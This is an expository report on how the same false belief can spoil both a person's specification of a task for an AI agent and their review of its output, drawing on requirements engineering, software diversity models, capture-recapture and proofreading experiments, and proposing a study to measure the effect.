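# Correlated failures between task specification and output review in AI oversight

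## What does it mean for a specification and a review to fail together?

A person who hands work to an AI system usually still writes the specification of what the system should do and reviews whether the result is acceptable. The specification and the review fail together when the same false belief or omission spoils both, so the person approves an error the review was meant to catch. Software engineers worried about this long before AI systems wrote software, because programmers who test their own programs face much the same problem. It now matters for AI oversight because people delegate whole tasks to agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with tools such as a code editor or a database.

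Intent is what the person wants the work to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The task specification is the written statement of what the AI system should do, such as a prompt, a requirements document or a set of rating instructions. The output is what the system returns, and output review is the judgement of whether to accept it. A specification fault is a departure from the intent in the specification, caused by an omission, an ambiguity, a false assumption or a wrong statement. An execution fault is a departure from a correct specification in the output. Either kind of fault becomes an escape if it enters the work and passes review. Specification and review show correlated failure when they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates escapes.

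### Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world

The distinction between intent and specification comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates it with software for a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying and anyone who has paid to be able to enter. These requirements concern only the world outside the computer. The computer cannot detect anyone entering. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send a signal to lock or unlock the turnstile. A specification must refer only to events like these, which the computer and the world share, and it can dictate only the ones the computer controls.

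Software that responds only to coins and pushes can keep entries from exceeding payments if three assumptions about turnstiles hold. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If one of them is wrong, for example because two children can slip through on one push, the software may follow its specification exactly while the zoo still lets people in free.

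Jackson and Zave used two grammatical terms for the difference. Requirements are "optative" (they express wishes), while statements about how turnstiles behave are "indicative" (they hold whatever the software does). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that draws on the pair's later paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), calls the indicative statements domain assumptions. It classes a specification as a wish too, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Looking back on that paper, Zave put its lesson strongly, saying that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

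Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply the scheme to coding agents. Let R be the requirement, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the world and P the program that the agent produces. Sound development then needs two things:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

In words, the specification S and the assumptions W together guarantee the requirement R, and the program P satisfies S. An execution fault breaks the second condition. A specification fault either breaks the first or leaves it dependent on a false W. Sion and April describe a conformance gap between S and P, a requirement gap between R and S, a model gap between W and the conditions in which the program is used, and an evaluation gap between S and the tests that the agent can see while it works. Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. They rely on a person and on experience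 after release to determine whether S and W were the right things to check against, and that person is often the one who wrote S.

### The clinic list

Suppose a clinic wants to call patients who have not seen a clinician in three months. An analyst asks an agent to list patients with "no appointment in 90 days". The clinic's database stores cancelled bookings in the same table as completed visits, with a status column to tell them apart, but the analyst has never thought about cancellations. The agent counts every row as an appointment, so a patient who cancelled an appointment scheduled for last month counts as recently seen and is left off the list. The analyst checks some of the listed patients, confirms that none has a booking in the past 90 days, and approves the list.

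Here R is that every patient unseen for 90 days should be on the list, S is that the list should include everyone with no row in the table for that period, and W is that each row records a visit. The output satisfies S, but W is false. Because the analyst believed W, they didn't mention cancellations in the request, and they took each row as a visit when reviewing the output. Even if they had looked up one of the missing patients, they would have seen the booking and thought it a good reason to leave that person out.

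Suppose instead that the agent uses 60 days where the request had 90, and the list includes someone whose last visit was 70 days ago. The analyst spots this execution fault at once because no false belief hides it. A colleague with the request in hand could spot it too.

Or suppose that the calls are about repeat prescriptions, which the analyst knows but never wrote down. The agent lists every unseen patient, including those who take no medication. An outside reviewer, who did not write the specification, compares the list with the request and finds nothing wrong. The analyst may notice the mistake as soon as they see a row with an empty medication field. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, but it still reserves a place for people in cases like this, where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received.

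The missing purpose and the forgotten cancellations are both faults in the specification, but they affect the author's review in opposite ways. Authors review worse than outsiders when the fault comes from a false belief they hold, and better when it comes from leaving out something they know. An experiment that pooled the two kinds of fault could show no difference between authors and outsiders even if both effects were large.

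The clinic story on its own does not show that authorship caused the escape. The analyst checked only patients on the list, and the error was that some patients were missing from it, so a stranger checking the same rows would also have approved it. The same-person effect is how many more errors escape when the author reviews the work than when someone else of equal skill does. A receptionist who handles cancellations every day might ask about them immediately, but the receptionist knows more about bookings than the analyst does, so a fair comparison needs a second analyst with the same training who did not write the request.

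### Three forms of overlap

In the clinic, the specification and the review overlap because one person did both. They can also overlap when a second person reviews the work using only the written instructions. A colleague who checks the list only against the request can miss the fault without sharing the analyst's belief, because the list matches the words "no appointment in 90 days" and the mistake is already in those words.

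In the remaining form of overlap, the same AI model does the work and checks it. An agent may write both a database query and its tests, or a fresh session of the same model may review the work. Sion and April explain that the agent derives both program and tests from its own reading of the specification, so if that reading is wrong, the program and tests agree with each other but not with the specification. They suspect that separate sessions of one model keep part of this correlation because they share training data and tendencies. The account of shared misreadings is still only an argument, because the agent wrote a correct program in all 15 runs of their main experiment, leaving no misreading to observe.

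Overlap through written instructions also occurs in the training of AI models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. The developer writes rating instructions that describe a good answer, and raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the best. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The rating instructions serve as the task specification and the raters' choices as the output review. If the instructions mistakenly favour a confident tone over accuracy, raters who follow them carefully will pass the mistake on to the reward model, and the trained model will sound confident when it should not.

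### Author blindness and its neighbours

The strong claim is that authors are systematically blind to their own specification faults, because they still hold the belief that caused the fault when they review. The classic version concerns programmers. The University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015), lecture slides on Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, gives three reasons for his rule that programmers should avoid testing their own programs: writers are bad proofreaders of their own work; most programmers cannot bring themselves to try to break what they have built; and if a programmer has misunderstood the problem, "it is likely that the programmer will carry the same misunderstanding into tests".

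Only the argument from misunderstanding is about a belief that undermines both steps. Reluctance to find fault would weaken a review of any error, including the 60-day slip. Myers's programmer has misread a problem statement, so a tester who reads it afresh might notice the mistake. In the clinic example, the statement itself is wrong, so a fresh reading may not reveal the error. The slides include a related question about outsiders: how likely is an "objective" third party to know what the stakeholder wants?

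People confuse the strong claim with two weaker ones, that some faults are hard for everyone to find and that reviewers are tired or trust the system too much. Either could let many faults through review, even if having the same person write the specification and review the output had no effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a seeded fault (one planted to measure how often people find it) that the automatic checks did not catch. One such program totalled a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have. Participants left 43 of 71 such faults unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out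 of 5.

That looks very like the analyst approving the list, but the researchers wrote the requirements, so the participants had no specification of their own whose gaps they could miss. The results fit the weaker claims. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which suggests that the difficulty of the faults mattered. Attention seems to have mattered too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between, though only six people contributed to the group of 11.

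Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives reasons for the difficulty that apply whether or not the reviewer wrote the request. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it to make progress, but a reviewer can approve AI-written code that has passed its tests while mistakenly believing they understand it. AI-written code also tends to look right when it is wrong, and people trust automated systems more than they should.

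The experiment by Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, comes closer to the strong claim because its 72 participants wrote their own instructions. Each used ChatGPT-4o, by then an old model, to produce a Python function from a short description that left many rules unstated. Participants who did not have to write a specification overestimated the share of hidden tests their code would pass by about 23 percentage points. Those who had to list prohibited behaviours, edge cases and conditions that must always hold underestimated it by about 22 points, even though their code failed fewer tests, an average of 11.4 out of 33 compared with 21.5 for the others. People who never thought of a case when asking may also fail to think of it when judging, which would explain these results. But vague requests may instead make everyone overconfident,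 and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations without a group of outside reviewers. The researchers also based some hidden tests on rules they found plausible, so participants could fail on rules they had never intended.

### Longer tasks and a smaller human role

Agents now work on long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tracks how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, for an agent that should succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR designs those tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can score, and notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Its figures therefore track progress in execution but leave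 out the step from intent to specification, where the clinic's list went wrong.

That step is also the one people keep for themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 171 users of coding agents about who should do what. Of those who answered, 83% gave the human the main or only say over what a task must achieve to be acceptable, and 86% did so for deciding whether a change is ready to ship. For writing the code and checking it with automatic tests, 66% favoured the agent. The respondents came through the researchers' own networks and LinkedIn groups and do not represent developers in general, but they mostly favoured human control at the start and end of a task, with the agent doing much of the work in between.

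The volume of AI output has the same effect. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Nobody can read that much line by line. Experienced developers instead steer agents by writing prompts, approving plans and validating results, all of which depend on the developer's own understanding of the task. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes people moving from author to supervisor, and sometimes to passive consumer, and proposes formal specifications as the only check that can keep up. But a formal version of the analyst's request, however exactly it stated which rows to count, would still be wrong if the analyst took every booking for a visit.

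Delegation also removes chances to notice the mistake by accident. An analyst who wrote the query by hand would have had to open the table and would probably have seen the status column.

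## How much does the overlap cost, and how could it be measured?

The rates of specification failure and review failure are not enough to calculate how many errors escape, because that also depends on how often the two failures coincide. Suppose that specifications get 5% of situations wrong, and that a reviewer shown an error in every situation would miss 25% of the errors. If the two failures were independent, an error would escape in 1.25% of situations. If reviewers missed every error in the specifications, the figure would rise to 5%, and if they were especially good at spotting those errors, it could be close to zero.

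### The escape formula

A task consists of cases, which are the kinds of situation the output has to handle, such as a patient with a cancelled booking. For case x, let s(x) be the chance that a person picked at random from some group gets x wrong in the specification. Let r(x) be the chance that a person from the same group, reviewing someone else's work, misses that error. We assume that the AI system follows the specification exactly, so every error in the specification reaches the output. E[ ] is the average over all cases, weighted by how often each one occurs.

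If a second person reviews the output and works separately from the author, the two failures are independent within any one case, and the chance of an escape on case x is s(x) times r(x). The average over all cases is then

E[s r] = E[s] E[r] + Cov(s, r)

E[s] E[r] is the product of the two overall failure rates. The covariance, Cov(s, r), is positive when the cases that authors tend to get wrong are also the ones that reviewers tend to miss. Two people who have never met can therefore fail together at a rate higher than this product, because they find the same cases hard.

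When the author does the review, the failures are no longer independent even within one case. The clinic analyst's false belief about cancelled bookings, for example, made both failures more likely. Let a(x) be the chance that an author who got x wrong then misses the error in review. The escape rate becomes

E[s a] = E[s] E[r] + Cov(s, r) + E[s (a − r)]

The added term, E[s (a − r)], is the same-person effect. For a single case x, s(a − r) is the covariance between one person's failure to specify x correctly and the same person's failure to notice the error, and the added term is the average of these covariances across cases. This holds if people review their own work as carefully as they review other people's. If they are more careless with their own, the term also includes that carelessness. Handing the review to another person from the same group removes only the same-person effect, so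 the shared difficulty, Cov(s, r), remains.

The same-person effect can also be negative. If the author knew something but left it out of the specification, such as the purpose of the clinic's calls, a is likely to be smaller than r, in which case switching reviewers makes things worse.

### Where the formula comes from

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect of shared difficulty for a different problem. Engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, on the theory that the programs would seldom fail at the same moment. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers and let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

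E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ is positive unless every input that comes up is equally hard. Even programs written in complete isolation will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as Knight and Leveson found when they tested 27 of them. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

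When failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs, assuming independence can greatly underestimate how often two programs fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99% of use and every program handles it correctly, so all the failures fall on the other four. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the actual rate in the example is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher.

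Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same process. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller allowed the two processes to differ, so that each has its own pattern of hard inputs. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than independence predicts. Writing a specification and reviewing an output also have different patterns of difficulty, so the two-term formula for s and r has Littlewood and Miller's form. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues applied both models to large pools of AI-written programs and found that pairing programs can improve reliability but does not eliminate correlated failures.

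The remaining term comes from Salako and Strigini (2013). *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* drops the assumption that the teams work in isolation and adds "common influences", meaning any uncertain event or circumstance that affects both programs, such as an error in the shared requirements or the choice of test cases. Its formula for joint failure has the product, the covariance of the two difficulties, and the average within-case covariance that the common influences create. The paper covers pairs of programs, and this report extends it to a person who reviews output from their own specification. The common influence is then the person's understanding of the task.

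Salako and Strigini also worked out when to separate two processes. Suppose a manager replaces an influence that acts on both processes with two separate influences of the same kind, one for each process. Joint failures cannot increase if the covariance created by the shared influence was never negative. If it was negative, the manager should leave the influence shared. For AI oversight, this means giving the review to someone else where the specification's author holds false beliefs, and keeping the author involved where they know things they didn't write down. The result depends on nothing else changing, which Salako and Strigini call the main challenge in using it. Bringing in a new reviewer who knows less about clinics would violate that condition.

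The written request is a common influence too. If a colleague judges the list against that request, the within-case covariance shrinks only to the extent that the colleague has another way of knowing what the clinic wants. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, met a similar difficulty with doctors who read breast X-rays alongside a computer that marks suspicious areas. The simple covariance formula would fit if doctor and computer searched each X-ray separately, but the doctors see the computer's marks, and Strigini and colleagues doubted that a doctor would judge an area the same way with and without a mark.

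### Putting numbers in

The example below uses invented figures to show how large each part could be. In it, 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Specification is wrong (s) | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Another person would miss the error (r) | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| The author misses their own error (a) | 50% | 90% | |
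| Escapes with another reviewer, as a share of all cases | 0.36% | 2.10% | 2.46% |
| Escapes with the author reviewing, as a share of all cases | 0.90% | 2.70% | 3.60% |

If the two failures were independent, errors would escape in 1.2% of cases, which is the product of the overall rates, 4.8% and 25%. Shared difficulty adds 1.26 percentage points, and the same-person effect adds another 1.14. In 10,000 cases, the author would let 360 errors through and a colleague 246, so changing the reviewer would prevent 114 escapes. This is a useful reduction, but the colleague would still let through about twice as many errors as the 120 expected under independence.

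Nearly half of the benefit of using a separate reviewer comes from easy cases, although they produce little more than a third of the errors. Someone else would usually catch an error on an easy case, so the author's failure to notice it makes the most difference there. On hard cases, most people miss the error regardless of who wrote the request.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes measuring dependence as the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example, this ratio is about 2 for the colleague and 3 for the author. The author's ratio alone does not show how much authorship matters, because most of the excess over 1 comes from shared difficulty.

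Small changes to the example can hide the same-person effect. Suppose most errors on hard cases involve things the author knew but left out of the specification, so authors miss only 50% of the errors on those cases while outsiders still miss 70%. Authors then let through errors in 2.40% of all cases, and outsiders in 2.46%. A study that compared only these totals would report no difference, even though authors miss two and a half times as many errors as outsiders on easy cases and almost 30% fewer on hard ones.

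An outside reviewer's lack of knowledge about the work can also cancel the benefit. If the reviewer misses 35% of errors on easy cases and 95% on hard ones, errors escape review in 3.48% of cases, which is hardly better than when the author does the review.

A study of people looking for seeded faults in software is evidence that shared difficulty is large in practice. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used results from computer science students who examined two simulated railway signalling programs with eight faults in each. Of the students, 27 read the code and 36 ran the programs to test them. The average code reader missed 42.6% of the faults. If every fault were equally hard to find, two code readers would both miss about 18% of them. Allowing for how often people missed each fault raises that to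 24.4%.

Pairing a code reader with a tester would leave only 18.9% of faults undetected, even though testers did worse than code readers on their own. The two methods tended to miss different faults. In one case 94% of testers missed a fault that only 15% of code readers missed, and for another fault the figures were 28% and 81%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the results for pairs from individual scores, which assumes that two people's chances of missing a given fault are independent. Even so, the figures show that a second reviewer who works differently (in the clinic, perhaps by asking the receptionist) can reduce shared difficulty, which a second reviewer of the same kind cannot do.

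Bishop reports a count that bears on whether specification faults in particular fall where checks are weak. In an experiment known as KFK, programmers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program from one specification. Of the 104 faults found, 12 concerned the specification, and 10 of those were among the 18 faults left after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the coding and design faults but only two of the specification faults. A strong overlap between specification and check would produce this pattern, but we cannot tell from the count whether it mattered who did the testing.

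### Estimating the errors that nobody found

An organisation can't measure its own escape rate directly, because nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed. Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed errors from the overlap between the errors two reviewers find. Biologists use the method to estimate animal populations. They mark and release one catch of animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked. Software engineers began to apply it to inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

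Suppose one reviewer finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the share of the second reviewer's faults that the first also found, m/n₂, should be close to the share of all N faults that the first reviewer found, n₁/N. Setting the two equal gives the estimate that *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* uses as its starting point:

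N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Now suppose an output has 40 faults, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any easy fault and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 18 faults, 16 easy and 2 hard, and 13 of them are on both lists. The estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 faults in total. The reviewers have found 23 between them, so about two seem to be left, when there are 17. The first reviewer found 72% of the faults on the second reviewer's list but only 45% of all the faults, because that list consists mostly of easy ones.

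Inspection studies find errors in the same direction. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software does not fully meet its assumptions, and they propose a correction based on experience. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared several versions of the method and concluded that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Few people who delegate a task to an AI system will have that many reviewers. The study also recommended a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

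Adding more reviewers would not solve the problem if they all work from the same written request. If the example had ten more faults that nobody could see because the request itself was wrong, both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 25. Capture-recapture can help estimate the number of faults that reviewers sometimes find, but not the number that no reviewer could find, because those faults never appear in the data.

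Comparing joint failures with the number predicted by independence can also mislead, because that prediction treats all tests as equally hard. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) counts how many tests two AI-written programs both fail. If one fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, independence predicts F₁ × F₂ / T shared failures. To account partly for differences in difficulty, the paper analyses tests of unusual inputs separately from tests of ordinary ones, but difficulty still varies within each group. To measure the effect of having the same person specify the task and review the output, the right comparison is with another person reviewing the same errors.

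### An experiment that would isolate the effect

An experiment to measure the overlap needs participants to write their own specifications, which they did not do in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. It also needs a known intent to score against, whereas Onagh and Nayebi partly had to guess the intent. To meet both needs, a client, such as a clinic manager, could decide the correct result for each of 50 cases before anyone starts. The answers would stay hidden, because participants who saw them would have little left to misunderstand. They would instead learn what the client wants from an interview and some sample records.

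Each participant then writes a specification, and an AI agent produces an output from it. The researchers compare the output with the client's answers and fix any execution faults, which gives them a full list of the natural specification faults before review begins. They also plant some faults. Each participant reviews two outputs in random order, one from their own specification and one from the specification of another participant with the same client. Each natural fault is therefore reviewed by both its author and someone who had the same briefing. Reviewers mark individual cases as right or wrong. The researchers also count how often reviewers reject correct cases, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

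Natural and seeded faults need separate scores because only natural faults can show the same-person effect. An author doesn't hold the false belief behind an error that somebody else planted. E[s (a − r)] is the rate at which natural faults occur, multiplied by the difference between how often authors and outsiders miss the same ones. Seeded execution faults, such as a list that uses 60 days where the request had 90, are a control. If authors also miss more of these in their own output, they probably check their own work less carefully, which would explain the gap without any false belief.

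Seeded faults also help measure how well people review easy cases, because authors rarely get those wrong and natural faults alone would provide little data. Planting an error in every kind of case, across the whole set of outputs, would give an estimate of r(x) for each kind, much as the railway experiment did for its 16 faults. The specifications themselves give s(x), and the shared difficulty, Cov(s, r), can be calculated from the two.

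Because everyone writes a specification before reviewing, the design can also separate the effect of holding a false belief from the effect of having written the request. Some outsiders will have made the same mistake as the author in their own specifications. If these outsiders miss the fault as often as the author does, the shared belief is enough to explain the result. If authors miss it more often, something about reviewing one's own work must also contribute.

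Two further steps would help to explain the result:

- After the reviews, the researchers ask each author about the faulty cases, for example whether a cancelled booking should count as a visit. The answers separate false beliefs from things the author knew but left out. Asking earlier would give the faults away.
- Half of the outsiders see the author's request beside the output, and half work only from the client's briefing. The difference between them shows how much of the mistake passes through the written words.

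The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose that authors detect 60% of their specification faults and outsiders detect 75%. For an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The invented figures in the table imply a wider gap, with authors catching 25% of their errors and outsiders catching 49%. About 60 judgements per arm would be enough to detect it.

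Independence matters because several judgements by one person give less information than the same number by different people. If specifications are wrong on 4.8% of cases, as in the table, each author would make about 2.4 natural faults in a 50-case task, so 150 judgements would require about 63 authors. A modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgements raises that to about 80. Reviewing the same faults in both arms would recover some precision, but comparing faults from false beliefs with faults from unwritten knowledge would require more people, because there must be enough judgements of each kind.

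## Do people miss more errors in text they wrote themselves?

Glenford Myers's rule that programmers should avoid testing their own programs rests partly on the claim that writers are bad at proofreading their own work. Psychologists have tested that claim by planting errors in essays and comparing how many the author and another reader find. In a small experiment published in 1993, authors did much worse than other readers. In later experiments, they did slightly better or about the same. Even a clear result would only partly answer the question about specifications, because the authors in these experiments were looking for errors made by somebody else.

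### Familiar text is easier to check

Before comparing authors with other readers, psychologists asked whether knowing a text makes its errors harder to see. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes how Levy tested this in 1983. One group read correct versions of short passages several times, then looked for errors in faulty versions. Another group saw only the faulty versions. People who already knew the passages found about 10% more of the errors and worked faster. However, all the errors were misspellings such as "ahout" for "about", so people could have found them by scanning for odd letter combinations.

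Levy and Begin (*Proofreading familiar text*, 1984) removed a possible flaw in Levy's design and got the same result. Levy, Newell and colleagues (*Processing changes across reading encounters*, 1986) then tested errors that were real words in the wrong place, such as "sail" for "sale" or "major" for "mayor". Familiarity still helped readers catch these errors, even though catching them requires following the meaning of the sentence. Readers also kept catching them when they read the same text repeatedly.

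A likely reason is that someone who already understands a passage has more attention to spare for individual words and can compare the page with what they remember. Levy's readers remembered correct text because they had learned each passage from a correct copy. Authors know their own text even better, but an author who has misunderstood something remembers the mistake, so comparing the page with memory won't reveal it.

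### Authors against other readers

In Daneman and Stainton's 1993 experiment, as Burgoyne recounts it, students spent half an hour writing an essay on student life. The researchers then planted errors in the essays, such as "student like" for "student life", and told everyone they had done so. Ten students proofread the essay they had just written, ten proofread someone else's after reading a correct copy three times, and ten proofread someone else's without having seen it before. Students proofreading their own essays found 20% fewer errors than those who had read the correct copy.

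The 20% figure overstates how much worse people are at finding errors in their own work, because the preview helped the other readers. Students who had the preview found 7% more errors than those who read the essay fresh, which implies a gap of about 13% between authors and fresh readers. The smaller gap is more relevant here because a colleague who reviews an AI system's output has rarely studied a correct version beforehand.

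Daneman and Stainton attributed the result to expectation-driven reading. People remember their own writing especially well, so they may register the word they expect without looking closely at the one on the page. Psychologists call this disadvantage the self-generation effect. On this account, familiarity with a text helps people find errors up to a point, after which it makes errors harder to find.

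A later experiment with a larger sample found the reverse, that people were better at finding errors in a passage they had written than in one by somebody else. A computer program created the errors by replacing function words (short grammatical words such as "of" and "the") with other real words. People probably did better on their own passage because they knew its wording well enough to notice a substituted word. Changing the appearance of the type, which makes a text look less familiar, seemed to weaken this advantage.

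Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012), in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, also found an advantage for writers on a simpler task. Thirty-six people wrote an essay, then searched for a particular letter while reading their own essay and another participant's, and they missed the letter less often in their own. If writers looked less closely at words they expected, they should have missed it more often. However, searching for a letter differs from looking for errors, and it may force people to look at words they would otherwise skim.

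Both sides of this dispute appeal to the author's memory of the wording. If some familiarity with a text helps people find errors but too much hinders them, a researcher can explain either result afterwards by assuming the right level of familiarity. Testing the explanation requires varying familiarity deliberately, which Burgoyne tried to do.

### Two larger experiments

Burgoyne ran two experiments with 163 students in total. Each student wrote an essay. Burgoyne then corrected the essays and planted 20 errors in each, some of them misspellings and others real words that did not fit. Students proofread either their own essay or another student's while a camera tracked their eyes.

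In the first experiment, authors found 88.6% of the errors and other readers found 83.3%, the opposite of what was predicted. The difference was about one error per essay and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .059). Burgoyne suggested that the authors might not have been familiar enough with their essays for their expectations to make them miss errors.

The second experiment therefore added a study step before proofreading for half of the students who had their own essay and half of those who had someone else's. Each of the four groups had 25 students.

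| Errors found | Without studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| Own essay | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| Someone else's essay | 85.6% | 88.8% |

When they hadn't studied, authors and other readers did equally well. Studying seemed to hurt authors and help other readers, as the theory predicts. Among those who had studied, the gap between authors and other readers was six percentage points, again close to significance (p = .051). But the theory's main prediction is that studying affects the two groups differently, and the test of that interaction was not close to significant (p = .194). It also isn't clear that studying made authors more familiar with their essays, because they scored almost perfectly on a memory test whether or not they had studied.

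Burgoyne combined four comparisons from the two experiments, including one of essays that students had written a week earlier. On average, authors did 0.11 standard deviations worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. Based on the spread of scores in the second experiment, that is about one percentage point worse, with a plausible range from six points worse to four points better. The range is approximate because the calculation treated the four comparisons as independent, although some students contributed to two of them.

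Both experiments were large enough to detect a difference of the size Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993. Neither found one, which is good evidence that the 1993 figure was too high but does not rule out a smaller effect. Burgoyne calculated that a study would need 4,298 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations.

Differences between people were easier to find. Students who proofread well in one session of the first experiment tended to do well in the next, and those who scored higher on reasoning tests found more errors. For errors of this kind, choosing a good proofreader may therefore matter more than choosing someone other than the author.

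### What the eye movements show

Readers' eyes move in jumps, separated by brief pauses, called fixations, when they take in the text. If authors rely on expectation, they should make fewer fixations and longer jumps. In Burgoyne's second experiment, authors who had studied their essay made an average of 707 fixations and finished in 163 seconds, compared with 857 fixations and 197 seconds for students who had studied someone else's. Both differences were significant on their own, but an analysis of all four groups found no significant effect of authorship, studying or the two combined.

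These figures fit expectation-driven reading, but boredom could be a simpler explanation. Both groups made about 4.3 fixations per second, of almost equal length. The students who checked their own essays mainly spent less time on the task, and they may have been bored with text they had written and then studied. Students who spent longer and made more fixations tended to find more errors, though the relationship was weak.

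Burgoyne did not check whether students had looked at the errors they missed. A reader may skip a wrong word, or look at it and still read it as the right one. Reading more slowly would help more with skipped words than with misread ones.

### Does waiting help?

Writing guides often tell people to put a text aside before checking it. The University of Washington's *Self-editing and Proofreading* (2026) recommends at least a week if there is time. The main experimental support comes from Daneman and Stainton, who had students proofread their own essays two weeks after writing them instead of 20 minutes after. These students found as many errors as people who had previewed someone else's essay. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the disadvantage seen after 20 minutes had come from extreme familiarity, which had faded after two weeks.

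This is weak evidence that a delay helps. The groups were so small that a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The disadvantage the delay was meant to remove also nearly disappeared in Burgoyne's larger experiments, where authors who had not studied their essays did as well as anyone else. A break may still help for ordinary reasons, such as reducing tiredness.

A break probably helps less with false beliefs. After two weeks, someone can forget how they worded a request and still hold the same beliefs. The clinic analyst would keep counting cancelled bookings as visits until they learned otherwise. The University of Washington also suggests reading a text backwards to focus on words and grammar instead of meaning. This may expose spelling mistakes, but it draws attention away from specification faults, which are errors in meaning.

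### Planted errors are other people's errors

The main limitation of these experiments is that researchers replaced the writers' own mistakes with new ones. The experiments therefore test whether familiarity with wording makes errors harder to notice, but not whether a belief that causes an error also keeps the writer from noticing it.

*Correcting text production errors* describes error analysis as work on mismatches between the text and the writer's mental picture of what it should be. When a researcher changes "life" to "like", the author's picture is still correct, so they can notice the mismatch by reading carefully. A writer who thinks "accomodate" is the right spelling sees no mismatch, however carefully they read. The analyst had the same problem, because their false belief about bookings was part of the picture they checked the list against.

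Burgoyne considered leaving the students' own mistakes in place, but the number and kind of mistakes would have differed from essay to essay, and he couldn't have told whether students knew about them without asking. He also avoided planting errors that involved commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there" or "whether" and "weather". That was sensible for an experiment about attention, but it removed the errors most like a specification fault, because a student who can't tell "their" from "there" may make the mistake while writing and approve it while proofreading for the same reason.

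The proofreading experiments match the seeded-fault control in the experiment proposed in the previous section, but lack its main comparison. Their results suggest that familiarity with a text makes people miss only slightly more errors on average, at least when they know that errors are present. Reviewers of AI output usually don't know that, and they may read less attentively than students who have been told to expect errors.

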